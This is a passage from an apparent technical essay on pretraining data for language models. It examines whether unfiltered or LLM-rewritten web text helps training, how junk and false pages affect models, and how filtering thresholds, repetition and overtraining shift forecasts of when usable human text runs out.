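For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave lower error than all five filtered versions. The larger the model, the earlier this happened. With 1 billion parameters, one epoch on the unfiltered sample matched the best result from any amount of training on the RefinedWeb version. The lowest error was 3.37, a perplexity of about 29, and it was still falling as models grew.

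Unfiltered text was the worst choice at the lowest compute budgets and the best at the highest. Models with 15 million parameters performed worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on the output of any of the four looser filters, even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 epochs.

The DCLM-Baseline version had only 14 million tokens, so it might have done worse only because it was so small. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version contained, and large models still did better on the unfiltered sample. Results on three question-answering tests followed roughly the same pattern as prediction error but were much noisier.

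The English filter accounts for most of the text that RefinedWeb's rules and the DCLM pipeline remove, so much of the removed text isn't junk. Some of what the filter removes is garbled text that the language detector couldn't identify, but a great deal must be ordinary writing in other languages. It is surprising that such text helps a model predict English at all, but the result is weaker evidence about spam and keyword lists than the word "unfiltered" suggests.

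Even the loosest filter in the experiment also removes half of the tokens, so removing only the worst tenth might have beaten both the filtered and the unfiltered samples. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search every possible subset. Their results support using much more of the web than developers do now but don't establish that the last few percent are worth including.

### Random strings and shuffled words

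To find out how bad text can get before it does harm, Mohri and colleagues added deliberately bad documents to the 670-million-token sample. For one test, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together in random order. For another, they took web pages from outside the sample and shuffled the words on each page. In the most extreme case, they added eight times as much shuffled text as real text.

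Both kinds of junk raised the error of the 15-million-parameter model, and longer training didn't close the gap. The gap shrank with larger models. The models trained with random strings nearly matched those trained on the original sample, and a small amount of random strings slightly improved the results. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the random strings may have discouraged memorization, or may have helped because they resemble real text, with words of similar length separated by spaces.

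After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled pages than without them, except at the eightfold dose. Mohri and colleagues expect the model to do better at that dose too with more training, because its error was still falling when they stopped at 100 billion tokens. A model can still learn from a shuffled page about France that "France" and "Paris" are related, because the two words remain close together.

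The shuffled pages were new to the model, though, while 11 billion tokens amount to about 16 epochs over the original sample. The test therefore compared damaged new text with good text that the model had already seen many times. It doesn't show that a developer who still has unused intact pages should add shuffled ones.

Shuffling did do lasting harm at the first token of a document. Mohri and colleagues measured error separately for the opening tokens, using a dataset with twice as much shuffled text as real text, and found that the dataset's advantage disappeared at the first token. At that point a model has no evidence of whether the document is shuffled, so its prediction has to allow for both possibilities. A larger model would have the same problem, but the problem matters little when most predictions come later in a document.

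### Room for unrelated tasks

Mohri and colleagues suspect that a large model can handle junk with parts of its network that don't interfere with the parts it uses for good text, and that a small model has no room to do this. They prove a version of this idea for a much simpler system, a linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks at once. The model's rank, r, is the number of independent patterns it can represent, and it corresponds roughly to the size of a language model. In the simplest case, each task takes up one unit of rank. The best possible model learns the tasks that reduce total error most, and the avoidable error that remains is

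$$\sigma_{r+1}^2 + \sigma_{r+2}^2 + \cdots$$

where σ_j² is the error that results from ignoring the jth most important task.

Suppose that ignoring one useful task would add 9 units of error, ignoring another would add 4, and ignoring a junk task would add 6 because junk is so common in the data. A model of rank 2 learns the first useful task and the junk task, but not the second useful task. Without the junk, it would have learned both useful tasks. A model of rank 3 learns all three, so the junk does no harm.

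The proof assumes unlimited data and inputs that differ enough for the model to always identify the task. Strings of random letters come close to meeting the second condition, since a few letters are enough to identify the document as junk. The first token of a shuffled page doesn't meet it, and neither does a false statement on an ordinary-looking page.

### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

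The full DCLM pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample in these experiments. To predict what would happen with the full pool, Mohri and colleagues compared unfiltered text with text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules, using samples of several sizes. The table gives approximate crossing points for the 1-billion-parameter model and the number of epochs over the filtered text that the same amount of training would involve.

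| Unfiltered sample (billions of tokens) | Training tokens at the crossing (billions) | Epochs over the unfiltered sample | Equivalent epochs over the filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 23 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 77 |

When the sample grew 15-fold, the training needed to reach the crossing grew 150-fold. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* had raised the possibility that larger collections of images would cause such a delay. If model size stayed fixed, a large enough sample would prevent the crossing altogether, because error starts to rise again after very many epochs. The 80-million-parameter model reached a crossing with the smallest sample but not with the largest. The latest crossing that Mohri and colleagues observed came after about 122 epochs.

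A larger pool therefore requires a larger model. Mohri and colleagues estimated how much larger in two ways. Both calculate compute as six times parameters times training tokens. One assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, the ratio for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, and the other assumes four epochs over the pool. Both predict that unfiltered Common Crawl will overtake data filtered with RefinedWeb's rules at around 10³⁰ FLOP.

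The two estimates imply models of very different sizes. At 10³⁰ FLOP, a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 epochs over the 240 trillion tokens, while four epochs imply about 170 trillion parameters. Both estimates depend on the same crossings, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Both fit the data almost perfectly, but each fit uses only one point per model size, and some of the crossings are projected from runs that ended too early to reach them.

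A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If the model and the training text both grow in proportion to the pool, compute grows with the square of the pool's size. Starting from the 10-billion-token crossing at 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, this gives about 3.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the full pool. So 10³⁰ is a sensible extrapolation from these experiments, but an error of 0.2 in the exponent would change it more than sevenfold, and a small change in how models respond to repetition could remove the crossing.

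Duplicates add to the uncertainty because they are rare in small samples but common in the full pool. Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change their conclusion. Duplicates reduce the amount of distinct text, which could bring the crossing forward, but they also make the model train on the same passages more often. If the average passage appeared about four times, as in DCLM-Baseline, a model would train on it about 160 times in 42 epochs, which is more repetition than in any crossing Mohri and colleagues observed.

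### How far off 10³⁰ FLOP is

For comparison, Mohri and colleagues cite a training run of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Epoch AI gave the same figure for Grok 4 and listed it as the largest known run. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, a New York Times article reprinted in Italian, now gives a higher estimate of almost 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI hasn't published the number.

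The predicted crossing therefore requires about a thousand times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years. However, Epoch AI attributes about a third of past growth to longer training runs, and thinks progress could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers use more chips instead. Without that third, compute would grow about threefold a year and reach 10³⁰ FLOP around 2032.

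Even on the faster schedule, developers would run short of filtered text before unfiltered text became the better choice. Training a compute-optimal model on the 400 trillion tokens in the 2024 forecast would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a twentieth of the 10³⁰ FLOP at which training on the whole pool is predicted to beat training on the 13% that a filter keeps. But the higher-quality part of the rejected text should become worth using much earlier.

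Selecting data still helps at present training budgets. No direct reply to Mohri and colleagues' May 2026 paper seems to have appeared, but *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026), from the following month, deals with the same discarded text. Its researchers sorted low-scoring web pages by several traits, including timeliness, and chose different combinations for different skills. Models trained on the selected middle-tier pages beat models trained on the whole top tier by up to 10.9% on a mathematics test and 13.7% on coding. The rejected pages contained valuable text, but the researchers got these gains by filtering them again.

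Developers of new models also remain selective. Gao and colleagues trained their Loopie models for four epochs on strictly filtered web text, then on a second mixture of 1.26 trillion tokens. Only 2% of the second mixture was general web text that no model had rewritten, and the rest was mostly code, mathematics, synthetic text and examples of answered requests.

### Facts that junk crowds out

Junk text may do harm that barely shows up in average prediction error. A model predicts thousands of ordinary words for every rare fact it has to recall, so it could lose many such facts without much effect on the average. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured stored facts directly and found that junk could be very harmful.

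"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Because the facts were random, the paper could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored. Models similar to GPT-2 stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, in varying words, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

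Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven eighths of the training text junk, in the form of similar biographies of 100 million other people, far too many for the model to learn much about any of them. They increased total training so that the useful facts still appeared as often as before. The approximate capacities below follow from their reported losses.

| Other text in the training data | Appearances of each useful fact | Bits stored per parameter |
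|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| None | 1,000 | 2 |
| 100 million other people | 100 | 0.05 |
| 100 million other people | 300 | 0.33 |
| 100 million other people | 600 | 0.67 |
| 100 million other people | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 other people, repeated often | 100 | 1 |
| 100 million other people, useful text marked | 100 | 0.5 |
| 100 million other people, useful text marked | 300 | 1 |

When each fact appeared 100 times in training, junk reduced the knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20. Longer training recovered much of the loss, but even after 1,000 appearances the model stored well under half of what it would have stored without junk, so a developer would need a model about 2.6 times as large to hold the same facts.

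When the junk biographies were repetitive, describing only 1,000 people, the model learned the useful facts as well as it did with no junk. The harmful junk is an endless variety of facts that each appear only once or twice. Allen-Zhu and Li give the serial numbers of random products as an example from the web. A filter that mainly removes repeated slogans may therefore free up very little of a model's capacity for knowledge.

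These findings are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues, who cite them as support for the importance of model size. Allen-Zhu and Li measured what a model of fixed size can store, while Mohri and colleagues allowed the model to grow. The two studies also used different junk. A model can easily detect random letters, but nothing in the style of a biography shows whether its subject will matter later. Allen-Zhu and Li largely corrected this by putting a special token in front of every useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. The model learned by itself to prioritize text with this token. Labeling pages by source may therefore be an alternative to discarding the worse ones, at least for factual knowledge.

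The experiment is a limited guide to the web, because real pages contain more than lists of personal details and a developer rarely knows which facts users will ask about. But it shows that unfiltered text can harm a model in ways that a low average error wouldn't reveal, and the question-answering tests of Mohri and colleagues were too small and noisy to rule out such harm.

Mohri and colleagues also trained only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which divide some of their parameters into blocks and use only a few blocks for each token. Mohri and colleagues warn that such models can be less stable and may need more carefully chosen text. Allen-Zhu and Li found that they lose little storage capacity. A model with 32 experts per layer used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, but it stored just 1.3 times less per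 parameter than a dense model after 1,000 appearances of each fact, and 1.5 times less after 100. If the ability to keep junk separate depends on total size, mixtures of experts might reach the crossing with less compute, but this is a guess, because Allen-Zhu and Li didn't combine this test with junk text.

### Text that is false

A page of random letters teaches a model nothing about the capital of France, while a page that names Copenhagen as the capital can teach it a false answer. Mohri and colleagues expect a model trained on that claim often enough to learn the error. Making the model larger doesn't prevent this, because the training data still contains two conflicting answers to the same question.

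They describe the effect of a filter on such errors with a simple model in which the probability of an answer equals its share of the relevant passages. If a share p of these passages gives the right answer, and the filter keeps a share t of the right ones and f of the wrong ones, the filter reduces error by

$$-\ln\left(p + (1-p)\,\frac{f}{t}\right)$$

Filtering raises the probability of the correct answer only if it removes wrong passages at a higher rate than correct ones. If 90% of passages are correct, a filter that keeps half of the correct passages and a tenth of the wrong ones raises this probability from 90% to 98%. A strict filter that keeps 1% of the correct passages and 2% of the wrong ones lowers it from 90% to 82%.

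To estimate how common false text is, Mohri and colleagues took questions from four subjects in the MMLU test and searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to classify each page by whether it supported or contradicted the correct answer. The table gives the average number of pages in each category.

| Subject | Support | Contradict | Related, but neither | Unrelated |
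|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1 in every subject. This is encouraging, but Mohri and colleagues chose subjects with very rare keywords, and people who write about medical genetics usually know something about it. The ratio might be much worse for claims about vaccines, elections or miracle diets. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that Common Crawl contains conspiracy theories and that a model trained on all of it would probably learn some falsehoods.

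Existing quality filters may not help much with this problem. The copy of GPT-3's filter that Gururangan and colleagues built gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news articles, so for news its f and t would be about equal, and filtering would leave the balance of true and false statements about the same. An argument for discarding false text therefore supports checking facts, which none of the five filters does.

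Mohri and colleagues expect crawls later than those in the DCLM pool to contain more machine-written text, and don't know whether it will be harmful. By their reasoning, dull machine-written filler probably wouldn't harm a large model, but thousands of fluent pages that repeat the same invented fact could, because the right answer would make up a smaller share of the model's training text on the subject.

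## Whether rewriting makes discarded text usable

A developer who runs short of good pages can have a language model rewrite bad ones before training on them. The usual procedure starts with pages that have passed basic rules, though a quality classifier would reject most of these pages. The language model rewrites each page, and a classifier scores the results. The developer then mixes the rewrites that score above a threshold with the best original pages.

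Suppose a gardener's website contains this invented page:

> Home | Shop | Cart (0) DAHLIAS!! first frost last nite so up they come. cut stems to 4 in, shake dirt off, dont wash em if ur cellar is damp. box w dry sand. lost half to rot last yr :( 20% OFF GLOVES Share this

The rewritten version might be:

After the first frost, dig up dahlia tubers and cut the stems to four inches. Shake off the soil, but do not wash the tubers if your cellar is damp. Pack them in a box of dry sand and store them at 4 to 10 °C.

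The second version would do much better with most filters. It leaves out the menu and the advertisement, but also the mention of rotten tubers, the page's only first-hand observation. The advice on storage temperature is sound, but it isn't on the original page, so it must have come from the model.

### Recycling rejected pages

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, tested a version of this procedure that they call REWIRE. They started with 72 to 345 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had passed RefinedWeb's rules and deduplication. They used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to identify each page's purpose, plan a better version and write it, filling gaps with information the model had learned in training. They then kept the highest-scoring 10% of the original pages and the highest-scoring 10% of the rewrites.

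The table gives average scores on 22 tasks. Models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, so those whose data included rewrites repeated their text about twice, while those trained on only the best originals repeated theirs about four times.

| Model size (parameters) | Best originals | Best originals and rewrites | Best originals from a pool twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 28.9 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
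| 3 billion | 36.2 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| 7 billion | 42.0 | 44.5 | 42.5 |

Rewriting helped more than doubling the supply of web pages did. But for the model with 3 billion parameters, this result depends on the mixture. The score was 37.5 when originals made up 60% of the text and only 36.4 when originals and rewrites were mixed equally. Rewrites alone did worse than originals alone at both model sizes where Nguyen and colleagues tested them.

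Pages that the filter had rejected supplied 81.7% of the added documents. Rejected pages made up about 90% of the pool, so choosing rewrites at random would have produced a higher share. A page's score before rewriting was only weakly correlated with its score afterward (0.18). A good score for a rewrite is therefore weak evidence that the original contained anything useful.

In one example, a spam page consists of random words with the phrase "insert excel into onenote" scattered among them. Llama rewrote it as an orderly guide to putting a spreadsheet into Microsoft's note-taking program, with numbered steps for three methods. The problem is that only the topic came from the page, and Llama generated all of the steps.

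Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this freedom could introduce invented facts, but in their tests it didn't make the models less truthful overall. With the largest model, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 23.4% to 26.6%.

### Keeping rewrites faithful

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, tried to stop the rewriting model from adding or losing so much. They trained small models, with 1 or 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs and learns to produce those that earn a higher reward. The reward for each rewrite was

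$$\text{reward} = 3\,(q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}}) + m + s + \ell$$

Here q is a quality score with a maximum of 5. Each of the other terms is 1 if the rewrite passes a test and 0 if it fails. The term m tests whether the rewrite is close enough in meaning to the original, according to an automatic measure, s tests whether it keeps the same kind of structure, and ℓ tests whether it is at most 1.25 times as long as the original.

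With the better of the two rewriting models, adding rewrites raised the average score from 19.0 to 21.7 (14.5%) for models with 400 million parameters, from 28.6 to 29.9 (4.7%) for 1.4 billion, and from 35.4 to 36.7 (3.7%) for 2.8 billion. REWIRE's published rewrites gave less than half the improvement at each size. Faithfulness mattered greatly. When Yu and Xiong dropped the last three terms of the reward, the smallest model scored only 19.5.

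In this experiment, 63.5% of the rewrites that passed the filter came from rejected pages. Yu and Xiong also tried rewriting only the rejected pages and got 77.2% of the gain. Since their method discourages adding content, this is better evidence than REWIRE's that the rejected pages themselves contained something worth learning. But the test used only the smallest model, and it's unclear how the benefit changes with model size, since REWIRE's gains grew with larger models while RePro's relative gains shrank.

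If a page contains an error, a faithful rewrite would repeat it in better prose, which would make the error more likely to pass the filter.

The computing power required is unlikely to prevent discarded text from being rewritten. Rewriting 100 trillion tokens on 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips would take about a year at REWIRE's rate, or about four days at the rate of RePro's smaller model.

### How much the original still matters

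Two other studies compared rewritten poor pages with rewritten good ones. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter model to turn pages with the lowest and highest educational scores in FineWeb into tutorials. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report from the data-curation company DatologyAI, describes a similar experiment with pages from RedPajama. In every row of the table, good original pages make up half of the training text. The two studies used different tests, so their scores are comparable only within a column.

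| Other half of the training text | Niklaus and colleagues | *BeyondWeb* |
|---|---|---|
| Good pages, not rewritten | 11.8 | 45.5 |
| Poor pages, not rewritten | – | 45.6 |
| Poor pages, rewritten | 13.0 | 48.6 |
| Good pages, rewritten | 14.3 | 49.2 |

Rewritten poor pages were better than unaltered good pages. Rewritten good pages were better still, although in *BeyondWeb* they were the same pages that made up the other half. Much of the benefit must therefore come from rewriting itself. Part of it may come from the format. Niklaus and colleagues found that turning pages into tables with questions raised a reading-comprehension score by 18.7 points but lowered scores on everyday reasoning, and they warn against mistaking text that resembles the tests for text that is better in general.

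Rewritten poor pages also seem to need mixing with good pages. When Niklaus and colleagues mixed them with poor originals, the score was only 9.6. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026) got a similar result in Portuguese in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*. They further trained a 7-billion-parameter English model on either good or poor pages, with and without rewrites of the same pages. Rewriting added 3.4 points for the good pages and 0.5 for the poor ones. A 1.1-billion-parameter model showed no such clear pattern.

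German developers had more success in *From Data to Device*. They rewrote 83.9 billion tokens of text into 73.3 billion, and models trained only on the rewrites did about as well as models trained on text that was better to begin with. However, their source pages had educational scores between 1.5 and 2, just below the better groups, while Almeida and colleagues used pages scoring as low as 0.5. Perhaps rewriting works best on pages that narrowly miss the threshold.

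To get more training text, NVIDIA rewrote pages from the second-highest quality level of Nemotron-CC, its filtered web dataset. For earlier models it had rewritten only the top level. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), applying five rewriting instructions to the second level, using 110 crawls, produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. That is about four times as much text as this level contained in the original dataset, so most of the increase must be multiple versions of the same pages. NVIDIA was already training on these pages, so they weren't discarded text.

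NVIDIA also translated web pages from nine languages into English and kept the translations that its classifiers scored highly. After training had begun, it noticed that some of these were advertisements and everyday conversations with little information. For the published dataset, it added another filter, which removed about 10.6% of the tokens and slightly improved test results. The classifiers had been trained to judge web pages written by people, so they may have scored fluent machine translations too highly.

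### Effective tokens

Rewriting can also get more out of text that a filter has accepted. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) gave models only a tenth of their compute-optimal amount of text, drawn from DCLM-Baseline. Their method, SynPro, trains a model on this text and on rewrites of it until the model stops improving. SynPro then adjusts the rewriting models to favor material that the model being trained hasn't yet learned, produces new rewrites and resumes training.

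They measured the results in effective tokens, meaning the amount of fresh text that would give the same accuracy in a single pass.

| Model size (parameters) | Unique tokens available (billions) | Effective tokens, repetition (billions) | Effective tokens, SynPro (billions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 | 6.6 | 34.1 | 5.2 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 | 15.5 | 57.4 | 3.7 |
| 2 billion | 4.0 | 21.8 | 73.9 | 3.4 |

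The ratio of 5.2 comes from a 3.5-point difference in accuracy (50.3% against 46.8%). As in the studies of repetition, a small difference or error in the results corresponds to a very large number of tokens. The ratio was also lower for the larger models.

The two larger models did slightly better than models trained on more than 17 times as much fresh text. The information in the original pages can hardly explain that. SynPro's reward favors text that resembles a separate collection of language tasks, and the tests also consist of questions, so the rewrites may have prepared the models for this kind of test. But Yu and Xiong took care to keep the rewriting models from adding their own knowledge. Before training, the model that turned pages into questions and answers gave wrong or unsupported answers 57% of the time; afterward, 96% of its output was faithful to the source.

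Yu and Xiong conclude that human text is "underutilized, not exhausted." Their experiment supports "underutilized" for small models, but it can't show how much usable text the rejected part of the web contains, because they didn't use any text from that part.

### Whether a rewritten page is human text

Villalobos and colleagues count only human text in the stock, so a rewritten page doesn't belong in it. They treat synthetic data as one way to make progress after human text runs out. But the discarded page about storing dahlia tubers contains human knowledge, and a filter that rejects the page removes that knowledge from the usable stock. If a model can learn how to store the tubers from a rewrite, it seems odd to count the knowledge as unavailable because the rewrite was machine-generated.

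The strongest theoretical reason not to count rewrites is a result called the data processing inequality. Let X be the facts about the world that a page reflects, Y the page and Z a rewrite made from Y alone. Then

$$I(X; Z) \le I(X; Y)$$

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Ten rewrites of the dahlia page can't reveal more about dahlias than the page did. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies this result to synthetic data and concludes that such data can help only if the process brings in information from outside.

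A rewriting model does add some information that the original text lacked, because it was trained on a great deal of other text. But the steps in the spreadsheet guide probably came from help pages and tutorials in Llama's training text, which a forecast of the stock already includes. Adding the guide to the stock would count those steps twice.

The inequality also leaves out the effort of learning. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that mathematicians gain knowledge by reasoning from axioms that already imply every theorem. A learner with limited computing power may also learn more from a clear version of a page than from a garbled one, even if both contain the same facts. The results of Niklaus and colleagues fit this view. Rewriting models with up to 27 billion parameters were generally no more useful than one with 1 billion, which would be surprising if the benefit came mainly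 from information stored in the rewriting model.

A forecast could allow for both arguments by counting each source text once, however many versions of it exist. Suppose 1 trillion tokens pass a filter, a developer rewrites each of those pages once at equal length, and rewriting also makes 0.5 trillion tokens of rejected text usable. The training dataset could hold 2.5 trillion tokens, but the usable stock would grow only from 1 trillion to 1.5 trillion. The rewrites of the pages that passed belong in the repetition factor, because they are another way of training on the same text more than once.

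Counted this way, REWIRE's rewrites would add roughly 80% to the good text instead of doubling it, and RePro's would add about 64%. Both figures are upper limits, since some of the pages counted, like the spam page, contributed only a topic. Researchers could find out how many by giving the rewriting model only the topic of each rejected page and comparing the result with a rewrite of the full page. Nguyen and colleagues left text generated from topics out of their comparisons because they considered it a different kind of method.

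## How far the exhaustion date moves with the threshold

Looser filters, repetition and rewriting all enlarge the stock of text. The faster demand grows, the less they delay exhaustion, because a developer whose datasets more than double every year soon uses up even a large addition.

### Converting text into years

In their 2024 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the largest datasets grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this means 2.4-fold growth. They let the stock grow by 0% to 10% a year, and the middle value of 5% equals 0.021 orders of magnitude. If the largest dataset now has D tokens and the stock has S, the two will be equal after t years when

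$$D \times 10^{0.38t} = S \times 10^{0.021t}$$

Solving for t gives

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(S/D)}{0.359}$$

Multiplying the stock by k therefore delays the exhaustion date by

$$\frac{\log_{10} k}{0.359} \text{ years}$$

A stock twice as large lasts about ten months longer, and one ten times as large lasts 2.8 years longer. The forecast's range for the usable share, 10% to 40%, is a factor of four, which moves the exhaustion date by 1.7 years. The delay depends only on the ratio between the two stocks, so loosening a filter to keep 4% of the web instead of 1% delays exhaustion as much as loosening it to keep 100% instead of 25%.

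The table starts with a dataset of 10 trillion tokens at the beginning of 2024 and a raw stock of 510 trillion. The last column assumes that repetition makes the usable text worth four times as much, which adds 1.7 years to every date.

| Usable share of the web | Usable stock in 2024 (trillions of tokens) | Exhaustion date without repetition | Exhaustion date with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 510 | 2028.8 | 2030.4 |
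| 40% | 204 | 2027.6 | 2029.3 |
| 20% | 102 | 2026.8 | 2028.5 |
| 10% | 51 | 2026.0 | 2027.6 |
| 2% | 10 | 2024.0 | 2025.7 |

These dates are illustrative because they assume that demand grows at a constant rate, regardless of changes in computing power or budgets. With a usable share of 20% and a repetition factor of 3, both near the middle of the published forecast's ranges, the formula gives 2028.1, close to the forecast's median of 2028.

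The bottom row shows the risk of applying one pool's retention rate to another. Mohri and colleagues found that the DCLM-Baseline pipeline keeps 2.1% of its raw text, which includes duplicates and text in every language. If the same share applied to the indexed web, developers would have run out of usable text at the start of 2024, yet Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens more than a year later.

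The pipeline's strictness also suits short training runs. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* notes that the top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens, whereas developers typically train production models on more than 15 trillion.

### Why the choice mattered more in 2022

In the 2022 forecast, "low-quality" text runs out 8 years later than high-quality text under one projection of demand and 16 years later under the other. The low-quality stock is about 80 times the size of the high-quality stock. At the growth rates in the 2024 forecast, an 80-fold difference in stock would delay exhaustion by only 5.3 years.

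Demand grew more slowly in the earlier forecast. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2022 that language datasets doubled every 15.8 months, or about 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. Because the stock also grew by 7% a year, datasets gained on it by only 0.20 orders of magnitude a year, so an 80-fold difference in stock would move the exhaustion date by nine or ten years. The published difference is eight years, probably because the forecasters combined wide distributions instead of single values. Their projection of dataset size from computing power grew even more slowly, which explains the 16-year difference.

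The range of possible thresholds has also narrowed. The 2022 forecast compared text from trusted sources with all recorded language, while the 2024 forecast compares filters that differ by a factor of four. Even at the 2022 growth rates, a factor of four would have moved the exhaustion date by only three years. Most of the drop from 8 or more years to 1.7 is therefore due to the narrower range, and the rest is due to faster growth in demand.

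### Ranking the uncertainties

The next table varies one input at a time around the central case of a 20% usable share and a repetition factor of 3.

| Input | Range | Difference in exhaustion date (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text on the indexed web | 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens | 3.4 |
| Growth of the largest datasets | 0.27 to 0.48 orders of magnitude a year | 2.7 |
| Usable share | 10% to 40% | 1.7 |
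| Repetition factor | 2 to 5 | 1.1 |
| Overtraining | none to fivefold | 1.0 |
| Growth of the stock | 0% to 10% a year | 0.5 |

Uncertainty about the size of the web contributes most to the uncertainty in the exhaustion date. If the errors in all the inputs except overtraining are independent, they combine to give a range of about 4.8 years. Knowing the size of the web exactly would narrow this range to 3.4 years, while knowing the usable share exactly would narrow it only to 4.5. The published 80% interval, 2026 to 2032, is wider, probably because it also includes the slower projection based on computing power.

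The threshold could matter more than the table suggests, because the range of 10% to 40% may be too narrow. Nemotron-CC keeps about 78% of its deduplicated text. Across a range from 10% to 78%, the exhaustion date would move by 2.5 years, almost as much as it moves with the uncertainty about growth in demand.

Overtraining means training a smaller model on more text than the compute-optimal rule recommends, which makes the model cheaper to run. If a developer wants f times the usual 20 tokens per parameter without using more compute, the model must be √f times smaller and the dataset √f times larger. Fivefold overtraining makes the dataset 2.2 times as large and brings exhaustion forward by about a year. Hundredfold overtraining makes it ten times as large and brings exhaustion forward by 2.8 years.

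These results match the published dates. Epoch AI projects exhaustion in 2027 if models are overtrained fivefold and in 2025 if they are overtrained a hundredfold. It classes Meta's Llama 3-70B as tenfold overtrained, which would bring exhaustion forward by 1.4 years if the developers of the largest models did the same. It also calculates that overtraining by up to a hundredfold could maximize profits, depending on how much usage rises as models improve. A commercial decision about model size could therefore move the date more than the full range of thresholds in the 2024 forecast does.

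The growth rate of the stock hardly affects the exhaustion date. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses 3% a year for web text, and replacing 5% with 3% moves the central date by about a month.

### If filters loosen as compute grows

A fixed usable share assumes that developers will filter as strictly in 2030 as in 2024. They may not, because a larger training budget makes a looser filter more attractive. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* fits a curve to the best percentage of tokens to keep, F, for a compute-optimal model trained with C FLOP:

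$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the best share grows by about half each year. On a second collection of web pages, the exponent was 0.14 instead of 0.25, so the best share grows by a quarter each year. The shift was also much more gradual when the researchers kept model size fixed and only lengthened training.

The curve is an unreliable guide to the share itself. It reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even though it is flatter than the study's rounded results suggest. Developers of larger models still filter their text. The growth rates are also extrapolations, but they allow a rough test of what loosening the threshold could do.

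If the usable share was 20% in 2024 and grows by a quarter each year, the central exhaustion date moves from 2028.1 to 2029.7, by which time developers would be keeping about 72% of the web. If the share instead grows by half each year, it reaches 100% at the start of 2028, when the filter can't be loosened any further, and the date moves to 2030.1. Using the whole web instead of the best fifth therefore delays exhaustion by just under two years.

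Even that delay depends on treating rejected text as equally useful as accepted text. The next table includes the whole web but gives each token outside the best fifth a lower value. The repetition factor is still 3 for all text.

| Value of a rejected token relative to a good one | Effective stock in 2024 (trillions of tokens) | Exhaustion date |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 306 | 2028.1 |
| 10% | 428 | 2028.5 |
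| 25% | 612 | 2029.0 |
| 50% | 918 | 2029.5 |
| 100% | 1,530 | 2030.1 |

Even if rejected text is worth a tenth as much as good text, including it delays exhaustion by about five months, because there is four times as much of it. Researchers don't know which row of the table is closest to the truth, but the date moves by no more than two years unless rejected text does harm.

### A period of rising cost

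Developers who can repeat good text or accept worse text need more compute for each further gain than for the last, but their supply doesn't end suddenly. Suppose, for simplicity, that the web holds 100 trillion good tokens and 400 trillion rejected ones, that nobody writes anything new, and that a rejected token is worth a quarter of a good one. Suppose also that four further passes over any text are each worth, on average, half as much as the first, in line with Chai and Xiong's measurements.

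| Additional training text | Tokens processed per good fresh token's worth of learning | Total demand met (trillions of good fresh tokens) | Total tokens processed (trillions) | Year demand reaches this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good text, first pass | 1 | 100 | 100 | 2026.6 |
| Good text, four more passes | 2 | 300 | 500 | 2027.9 |
| Rejected text, first pass | 4 | 400 | 900 | 2028.2 |
| Rejected text, four more passes | 8 | 600 | 2,500 | 2028.7 |

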